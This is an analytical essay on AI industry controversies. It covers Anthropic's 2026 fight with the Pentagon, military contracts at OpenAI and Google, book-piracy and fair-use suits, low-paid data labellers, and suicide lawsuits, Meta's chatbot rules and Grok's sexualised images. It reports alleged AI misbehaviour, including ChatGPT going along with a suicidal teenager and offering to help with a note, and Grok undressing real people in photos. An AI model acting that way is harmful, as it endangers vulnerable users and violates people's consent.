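American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's lawsuit, set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for others, and let them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting AI select and attack people without a human decision.

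In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people on its own, and that surveillance law was written before AI made surveillance on this scale possible. If an analyst needs an hour to go through one person's movements, messages and purchases, doing this once for 340 million Americans would take 170,000 analysts a full year. No government could quietly hire that many people, but it could use copies of a model to do the work.

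Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, the two sides were arguing over uses that neither wanted. But the law permits more than Parnell implied. For example, agencies have bought Americans' location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. The main rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

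### From negotiation to blacklist

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin later pointed out that the government would be treating Anthropic as essential to national security if it invoked the act, but as a danger to national security if it applied the label.

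Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the military six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth mocked the company's "effective altruism" and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, which reproduces Lin's first decision in the case, gives examples of how broad these bans were. The National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and a company that used Claude in a customer-service chatbot could not have been a defence contractor.

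The formal label followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, called Anthropic a "hostile party". On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had applied the label under two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures she was reviewing, and on 27 August she ruled against most of them. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law aimed at saboteurs. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

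Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it couldn't do so, and the government abandoned the claim. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, although the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on the other label and reached the opposite conclusion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that two of the three judges found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. They noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's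 views on regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the appeals court did not have to defend Trump's ban or Hegseth's order to contractors. But the judges disagree about the government's motive, and Lin has the better evidence. If the department had only wanted a supplier with fewer conditions, it could have let the contract end without stopping contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. The majority's worry about unpredictable models also applies to Anthropic's competitors. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect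 than any other AI model, and by June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, as Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported.

The label the appeals court upheld still keeps Claude out of Pentagon work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Pentagon's progress in replacing Claude as of September. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, Vincent reported on 21 October. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s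 Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing.

Meanwhile, other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, the company's most capable model at the time. It is hard to see why an intelligence agency would do this if the government really believed that Anthropic might sabotage its models.

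### What OpenAI agreed to

Altman told his staff on 27 February that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits, and that night he announced an agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks. OpenAI accepted the use of its AI for "all lawful purposes". In the passages OpenAI published, the Pentagon agreed not to let the AI independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The first version of the surveillance clause mostly referred to existing law. OpenAI said the agreement was tied to these laws and policies as they stood, so later changes would not loosen its limits.

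This wording let the Pentagon say it had given up no lawful use and OpenAI say it had protected its principles. But OpenAI's original terms added little to rules the Pentagon already had to follow, whereas Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses whether or not they were lawful.

Many users objected. Sensor Tower, which tracks apps, estimated that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as the day before, and Claude became the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned, saying that the company had not deliberated enough about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to court records in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

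Altman admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and within days he announced stronger wording. The Pentagon agreed not to use the system intentionally for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. It also agreed that its intelligence agencies could not use OpenAI's services without a further contract change. The clause about purchased data goes beyond existing law, so the protests achieved something. But the restriction covers only intentional surveillance, and it begins with the words "consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could use to narrow it.

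### Google's pledge

Google once promised much more than either company. In 2018 about 4,000 of its employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025 it removed both pledges. Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika defended the change by saying that global competition for AI leadership was growing and that democracies should lead AI development.

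Google's employees had less success after 2018. Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter in 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts. That year Google dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In April 2026 hundreds of employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. *The Information* reported almost immediately that Google had signed a classified agreement for "any lawful government purpose". According to that report, the agreement included a statement that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions.

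In 2018 Google had only a small contract to lose, and its researchers were scarce and might leave. By 2026 its main rivals were also selling to the Pentagon, so a researcher who objected had fewer places to go. Google's 2018 pledge lasted less than seven years. The company could withdraw it at any time, as Anthropic could with its promise to pause.

### Too much military work, or too little?

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records The Intercept sued to obtain. People who think AI companies should do no military work find Anthropic's stand unimpressive, and they have a point. Its terms allowed Claude to help plan attacks as long as a human made the final decision. The military said humans do make the final decisions when it uses AI in its conflict with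 Iran, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But an officer who has a minute to approve each target suggested by a model may barely review it. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons wasn't permanent, since Amodei offered to help make them reliable. Its limit on mass surveillance didn't protect anyone outside the United States.

Critics also say the companies gave up their principles for money. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to American military agencies that November. The contracts are too small to explain these changes. The Pentagon offered Google, like Anthropic, up to $200 million in 2025, less than 0.1% of the 2024 revenue of Google's parent company, which was $350 billion. Goodwill in Washington is probably worth much more, because the government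 also decides on antitrust cases, chip exports and AI regulation. Anthropic's refusal went against its financial interests, at least at first. The company told the court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

The companies' main defence is that democracies need the best AI because authoritarian states will use AI against them. This is the race argument applied to countries, and it is stronger here than between companies, since an army that faces AI-guided weapons can't protect anyone by refusing to use AI. However, it doesn't justify every use. Amodei accepts the argument and so has supported military work, but he thinks a democracy that watches all its citizens with AI loses much of what it was defending. A company can therefore want to arm the government against China and still refuse to help it monitor Americans.

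Trump and Hegseth made the opposite complaint, that Anthropic wanted a veto over the military. Thayer (2026), who works at a think tank allied with Trump, makes this complaint more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that the military can't depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses. The appeals court likewise wrote that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the risks.

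Declining to sell something isn't a veto if the buyer can go elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. The complaint would have more force if every leading company imposed the same limits, because a few executives would then decide what the military could do, even if most voters disagreed. But when only one company refuses, the Pentagon can get nearly the same service from another, so a company's limits are easiest to defend when they have the least effect. A law passed by Congress would avoid this problem, because it would bind every supplier and voters could change it.

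The report of a veto may also have come from an attempt at compromise. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. A supplier might offer this to be flexible, but a general could reasonably fear having to call a software company during an attack.

### Who would know about a breach?

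Contractual limits are only useful if someone can notice a breach and do something about it. The three companies' terms compare as follows.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if lawful | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | System "not intended" for mass surveillance |
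| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human | None without "appropriate" human oversight |
| Means of checking | Cannot see the military's prompts | Runs its own safety filters and has security-cleared staff involved | Must adjust its filters if the government asks |

Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude, and once it has delivered a model to a classified network, it can't change the model or switch it off. To prove in court that it could not sabotage the military, Anthropic had to show that it also could not enforce its own terms. It would probably learn of a breach only from a contractor, a whistleblower or the press. Something similar happened after the January raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. News reports said that the military had used Claude, and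 that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about it. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use, but Michael still listed the executive's question among the reasons for distrusting the company. Suppliers will ask fewer such questions if the Pentagon treats asking as hostile.

OpenAI is better placed to notice misuse because it runs its models in the cloud instead of handing them over, keeps control of its safety filters and has staff with security clearances. In a memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei dismissed such protections as "safety theater", though he later apologised for the memo's tone. He was too dismissive, because a company that can see part of the work is more likely to catch a violation than one that can see none of it. But a filter that examines one request at a time could easily miss mass surveillance, because a request to summarise one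 person's travel records looks harmless even when it is one of ten million. Cleared employees also can't tell the public about classified work, though they can take concerns to an inspector general or to Congress.

Even when the facts are known, someone has to interpret the contract's terms, and under "all lawful uses" government lawyers would do most of this in secret. For years the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, with approval from a secret court. The public learned the details only when Edward Snowden leaked them in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme. Until then, the government would have called it a lawful use. Anthropic's broader exclusion would have given the company grounds to object if it had known about the programme.

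Anthropic's remedies would still have been weak. It could sue, but the government can often keep secret evidence out of court. The company could refuse to supply newer models, but the installed one would keep working. The government can retaliate far more effectively, as it showed in February. OpenAI has said it could end its agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms, but after seeing what happened to Anthropic, its directors would think hard before doing so.

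The terms may still restrain people inside the government. An official who wants to break a written limit has to persuade colleagues and lawyers to go along, and any of them might object or report it. The Pentagon probably would not have fought so hard over two sentences if it expected everyone to ignore them, although it may have cared more about the principle.

A company can also train a model to refuse certain tasks, and it will keep refusing them on a network the company can't see. This is the only limit that doesn't depend on the customer's cooperation, and the appeals court's majority counted it against Anthropic. It is not absurd to want a machine to refuse plainly illegal orders, as a soldier must, but a soldier usually knows more about the situation than a model does and answers to a military court for refusing wrongly. The Pentagon has good reason to want to know in advance what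 a model will refuse, and it could ask for that information in a contract without demanding that the model refuse nothing.

In July Congress was considering a defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from labelling an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). The bill would make refusal safer for a company, but the Pentagon could still buy the same service from a rival that accepted the terms.

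## Harm to authors, data workers and users

Some critics would rather start with people the industry has already hurt, because few outsiders can check how the Pentagon uses AI and the catastrophe that Hubinger fears hasn't happened. Anthropic copied authors' books from pirate websites. Workers in Nairobi read descriptions of child abuse for about $2 an hour or less. Parents found long conversations with a chatbot about suicide on their dead child's phone. Contracts, court files and chat records document much of this, although courts have ruled on only a small part of it.

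### Seven million pirated books

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copyrighted books from pirate websites, according to IP Update. It later bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. It wanted a permanent library of "all the books in the world", partly to train Claude. The company knew it could get books legally. Judge William Alsup, who heard the authors' lawsuit *Bartz v. Anthropic*, quoted Amodei's wish to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

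American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much was copied, and the effect on the original's market. According to *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the June 2025 ruling, Judge Alsup applied these factors separately to training and to the library. He held that training Claude on the books was fair use, because it served a very different purpose from the originals and the authors didn't allege that Claude had given users copies of their work. Scanning books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use. Keeping a library of pirated books was not, and all four factors counted against it.

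Alsup also doubted that any company could justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it used the copy for training and deleted it immediately. But he left that question open because Anthropic had kept its copies (extracts in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic*, 2025).

Anthropic then faced a trial on damages, which can reach $150,000 per book for deliberate infringement. At that rate, damages for the 482,460 books eventually covered would have come to $72 billion. The company settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the deal on 20 July 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per book before costs and fees, four times the usual legal minimum of $750. By April, owners had filed claims for 91.3%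 of the books. The authors gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying, but not over what Claude writes or anything the company does later. The Authors Guild reports that Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded. The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website said the first payments, about 70% of each award, should go out in the week of 23 November.

Authors often have to share the $3,000 with a publisher, and many get nothing. The settlement covers only books registered with the U.S. Copyright Office in time, which excludes many foreign books. Anthropic could afford the settlement, which was less than 1% of the company's $183 billion valuation at the time of the announcement. Buying seven million used books at an assumed $10 each would still have cost far less, at $70 million, or about a twentieth of the settlement. But piracy saved Anthropic time, which is valuable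 to a company racing its competitors.

### Is it fair to train on books at all?

Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case brought by 13 authors. He too found training highly transformative and said the authors therefore had to win decisively on harm to their market, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). They gave him no evidence of such harm.

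Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about what should count as harm. Authors fear that models will flood the market with competing books. Alsup thought this was like complaining that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a model can produce countless competing works. He is surely right about the scale, but Alsup has a point that copyright, which protects books from copying, was never meant to protect authors from competition. A higher court or Congress will probably have to choose between the two views. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the authors asked Chhabria in June 2026 for permission to appeal. Meta also faces a trial over book piracy on 3 May 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026).

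An appeals court has since ruled against a much smaller AI company, Ross Intelligence, which had used thousands of summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search engine. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held that this was not fair use because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the summaries for a very similar purpose. She noted that Ross's system returned passages from existing judgments and wrote nothing new, so the ruling may not apply to chatbots. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), by the writers' group Authors Alliance, calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

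The biggest undecided case is in New York, where *The New York Times*, the Authors Guild and others are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule on fair use without a trial, and he has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). OpenAI accuses the *Times* of seeking "an undeserved payday", and the United States government is among those supporting its view of fair use (Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The Wikimedia Foundation, which took neither side, thinks the training was probably fair use but that ChatGPT probably breaks the law when it fetches web pages and reproduces them in its answers. In December 2026 an appeals court revived a suit against OpenAI by two publishers, which a lower court had dismissed for lack of standing,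 meaning that they had not shown an injury a court could remedy (McDermott (2026), in *Second Circuit Gives Publishers Second Chance in Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*).

The stronger moral complaint against training is that the companies make money from millions of people's work, share almost none of the money with them, and sell a product that may reduce their income. A court could still find all of this lawful. Lack of consent can't be the whole complaint, because fair use exists to let people copy without it. A critic, for example, doesn't need a novelist's permission to quote the novel in a bad review. Training on pirated books is harder to defend, because even a student who learns to write from novels relies on someone having bought them.

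### Workers who read the worst text

Before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI needed labelled examples of abusive text to build a filter that could recognise it. In late 2021 it signed contracts worth about $200,000 with Sama, an American outsourcing company with staff in Nairobi. Billy Perrigo revealed the arrangement in *Time* in January 2023. About three dozen workers read passages describing child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide, and sorted them by type. Workers told Perrigo they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70.

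OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama said workers could earn up to $3.74, and that its fee also had to cover buildings, benefits and managers. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had left them mentally scarred. One described recurring visions after reading a passage about a man abusing an animal in front of a child. Sama offered counselling, but the workers said they got too little and that it didn't help. In 2023 several former workers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate.

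OpenAI replied that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that OpenAI had set no productivity targets. Companies that outsource usually make this defence, and it has some basis, since Sama hired the workers and set their wages. But OpenAI chose the supplier and knew what was in the text. It could also have afforded better terms. If the whole $200,000 went on work at $12.50 an hour, it bought 16,000 hours, so paying each worker another $2 an hour would have cost $32,000. In the month Perrigo's article appeared, Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI.

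In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Facebook moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, even though they were employed through a contractor, Sama. The ruling concerned social media and decided only that the case could go ahead, but the moderators' employment arrangement was much the same as that of data workers hired through contractors for AI companies.

A more serious defence is that the work protected other people. Somebody had to read abusive text so that hundreds of millions of users wouldn't receive it. Stopping the work also didn't help everyone who did it. Sama ended its contracts with OpenAI eight months early, after a separate project in which it collected images for OpenAI, including some that were illegal to possess in America. Some of the workers then lost their jobs, and others moved to projects that paid less. This is a good argument for doing the work, but it doesn't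 justify the conditions, because people who do necessary and dangerous work are still owed protection.

More recent evidence suggests that conditions vary widely. In 2025 the labour rights group Equidem recorded dozens of cases of psychological harm among data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya. The Alphabet Workers Union and the nonprofit TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States that year. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter of the workers relied on public assistance. The survey was small and a union helped to run it, so unhappy workers may have been more likely to answer. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train models, said that its contractors averaged more than $85 an hour. Companies pay more for scarce skills, and in a country with high unemployment they can apparently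 find enough people willing to read about child abuse for $2 an hour.

### An empire?

The journalist Karen Hao connects these complaints in her book *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI that also follows data workers in Kenya and Colombia and protesters against data centres in Chile. Hao argues that AI companies resemble colonial empires because they take resources that belong to others, such as writers' and artists' work, and exploit cheap labour. She says they also control what the public can learn about their technology by employing most of the researchers who study it. In her account, they justify this with a civilising mission, in which a good empire has to be strong enough to defeat an evil one.

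The last similarity is the most revealing because it restates the race argument. It also explains why Hao thinks good intentions don't help. People who believe they are saving humanity can treat a Kenyan worker's distress as minor by comparison. The comparison with empires is weakest on violence, which Hao doesn't claim the companies use on the scale of real empires. Sama's workers could resign, unlike conscripted labourers in a colony, though resigning is hard for someone with no other income. Clothing companies have also relied on poorly paid foreign contractors for decades, and people condemn that without calling it an empire.

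One of the book's most striking figures was wrong. Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned near Santiago could use more than a thousand times as much water as the 88,000 residents of Cerrillos, the district where it would stand. In November 2025 the blogger Andy Masley pointed out that this was implausible. The error came from confusing litres with cubic metres, which made the comparison a thousand times too large. Hao acknowledged the mistake and said she would correct it. The corrected figures show that the data centre would have used at most about as much water as the residents. That is still a lot in a drought, but it is a matter for a local planning dispute rather than an outrage. The error does not affect Hao's reporting about workers, which agrees with Perrigo's.

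### Deaths after conversations with ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that the chatbot gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family see signs of his plans, and offered to help with a suicide note. According to their complaint, OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened. They also allege that OpenAI compressed the safety testing of the model he used, GPT-4o, into a week to launch it before a Google product.

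OpenAI denies causing his death. It told the court that he had had suicidal thoughts for years, that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he got around its safeguards and broke its terms of use. The first two points matter a good deal for whether ChatGPT caused his death. The last is a poor moral defence, because OpenAI knew that teenagers used the product and that people in despair don't consult the terms of use. On the day the Raines sued, the company admitted that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", which are the conversations a lonely and desperate person is most likely to have.

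More families have since gone to court, and by 1 December 2026 a San Francisco court was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In the case it describes, a father says that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, filed three more suits in October over a death and mental health harms. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off the medicine that was keeping her alive.

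These are all allegations. The San Francisco court is now considering whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. An earlier case offers little guidance. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over her son's suicide, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The companies settled in January 2026, so no jury decided what had caused his death.

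It is very hard to tell from deaths alone whether ChatGPT makes suicide more common. In October 2025 about 800 million people used it each week. About 9 people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year, so if users are typical, roughly 72,000 of them would die that way in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If it raised or lowered the rate by 1%, the difference would be about 720 deaths, too few to detect in the statistics. Transcripts can help to answer the narrower question in a lawsuit, which is about what one chatbot wrote to one person.

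Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, and published the results in 2024. Thirty students said, without being asked, that the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Because the respondents had chosen the app and kept using it, the study can't show how often such apps do harm. But it makes a ban on emotional conversations look like a bad remedy. Helping thirty people also doesn't excuse a preventable failure with another.

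OpenAI has made real changes since the Raines sued. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, later began estimating users' ages, and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It reported that an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer unsatisfactory answers about self-harm than GPT-4o. It also estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that estimate, which is useful to its critics. But it released GPT-4o more than a year before it introduced most of these protections.

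American states are taking action while the families' cases continue. In October 2025, California passed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Florida is suing OpenAI and Altman under its consumer protection law, and a federal judge returned that case to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 14 October, eight more states filed coordinated suits. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, many of their accusations resemble those Meta settled with state attorneys general in August over teenagers and social media.

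### What Meta allowed and what Grok produced

In the Raine case, OpenAI can at least say that ChatGPT broke the company's rules, but Meta could not say this about some of its chatbots. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published extracts from an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable behaviour for the chatbots. It permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and listed complimenting a shirtless eight-year-old on his body as acceptable. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

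Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed these passages after Reuters asked about them, and called the examples mistakes inconsistent with its policies. That is hard to believe, given how many departments had approved the text. In a court filing that Reuters reported in January 2026, New Mexico's attorney general alleged that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots although his safety staff had raised concerns. Meta said the state was quoting selectively. It has since trained its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers, and in January it also suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. In March a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety, but that verdict concerned Facebook and Instagram, not the chatbot rules.

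The sexualised images made by xAI's Grok are themselves the harm, so there is no need to argue about cause. In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X found that they could post a photograph of a woman and have Grok publicly reply with a version showing her nearly naked. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised ones in 11 days, or 190 a minute, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not see users' requests, so it couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people who had not consented. X had also once sued the group, but the *New York Times*'s own estimate was still 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

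xAI had plenty of warning. Journalists had shown the previous August that Grok's "spicy" setting would undress celebrities, and workers who trained Grok told Business Insider in September that they had come across requests for sexual material involving children. Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that anyone who used it to make illegal content would face the consequences. Users do share the blame, as they would with any photo-editing software. However, Grok did the editing in seconds for people with no skill, and published the results to an audience. Competitors' image tools generally refused such requests, so xAI could have blocked them too.

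On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation on X to paying customers, so for several days it was charging for the feature that had caused the scandal. It then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. In March a Dutch court ordered xAI to stop Grok from undressing people in the Netherlands without their consent or be fined €100,000 a day. Campaigners had shown the court that they could still get around the new restrictions.

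### Does talk of extinction draw attention away?

Many people who work on these harms resent the attention given to the risk of human extinction, whether or not they think companies intend it as a distraction. They fear that money, talented students and regulators' time go to a hypothetical disaster instead of to people who are already being harmed. Bristow and colleagues also report the complaint that companies have sometimes punished staff for raising present harms and now spend heavily on the concerns of people worried about extinction. They add that some people in the latter group deny that resources are so unequal.

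Häggström (2024) explains in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* why talk of extinction could either reduce or increase attention to present harms. If the public has a fixed amount of attention for AI, more attention to extinction leaves less for everything else. But fear of extinction could also make people take the whole subject more seriously. If, to use invented numbers, total attention rose from 100 units to 150 while the share going to present harms fell from 60% to 45%, present harms would get 67.5 units instead of 60. They would get less than before only if their share fell below 40%.

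Häggström cites two preliminary studies from 2023. Grunewald found that several measures of interest in present harms rose substantially over the rest of the year after that spring's open letters about extinction. ChatGPT had recently increased public interest in AI, so the letters may not have caused the rise. Friedrich avoided this problem by running an experiment, and found that people who had first read about the dangers of advanced AI were more willing to support action on present harms. Häggström, whose own work is mostly on extinction risk, does not call this evidence conclusive. But Hoes and Gilardi's larger experiments also found no loss of concern about immediate harms.

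Lawmakers don't seem to have been distracted either. In 2025, California enacted SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk, and a law on companion chatbots within two weeks of each other. The eight states sued OpenAI five weeks after Coxon's resignation had filled the news with talk of extinction. This evidence doesn't cover budgets, though. A foundation that gives $10 million to alignment research can't give the same money to a union of data workers, and nobody seems to have measured how often grants involve that choice.

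Such a choice would hurt some victims more than others. If his parents' account is right, ChatGPT's failure with Adam Raine was partly an alignment failure, since the model kept going along with him when it should have resisted. Research on that problem could protect suicidal teenagers and, eventually, everyone else. It would not help a novelist whose book Anthropic pirated or a worker whom Sama paid $2 an hour. They depend on courts, unions and labour inspectors, so they have the most to lose if money and political effort go elsewhere.

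## Gebru and Torres's critique of longtermism in AI companies

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that influential people behind general AI hold beliefs under which a data worker's distress hardly counts, because an immense future outweighs it. Their criticism goes further than that of many people who object to talk of extinction only because it diverts attention from those AI is already harming. Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. (She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.) Torres is a philosopher who used to be a longtermist.

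Gebru and Torres published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*. They argue that seven movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and share a vision of a transformed humanity spreading through the universe. In their view, this vision motivates companies to build general AI and serves as an excuse for the harm they do in the process. Some of their evidence is shared members, money or texts, and some is only resemblance.

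### Seven movements

Globaia, which has published a digest of the paper, lists the leading figures of each movement. The table gives some of their connections to AI.

| Movement | Main idea | A connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to transcend human biology | Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order should expand without limit | Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part in the 1990s |
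| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring a sudden break in history | Google hired Ray Kurzweil, its best-known advocate |
| Cosmism | Humans should merge with machines and remake the universe | Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" |
| Rationalism | People should correct their biases and reason with probabilities | Altman credits Yudkowsky with a part in OpenAI's founding |
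| Effective altruism | People should calculate how to do the most good | Many members work on AI safety |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-run future is a key priority | Musk called MacAskill's book "a close match for my philosophy" |

The same few people recur, and some have connections that the table doesn't show. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had worked for Goertzel and suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to him. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and two institutes on existential risk, was an early investor in DeepMind.

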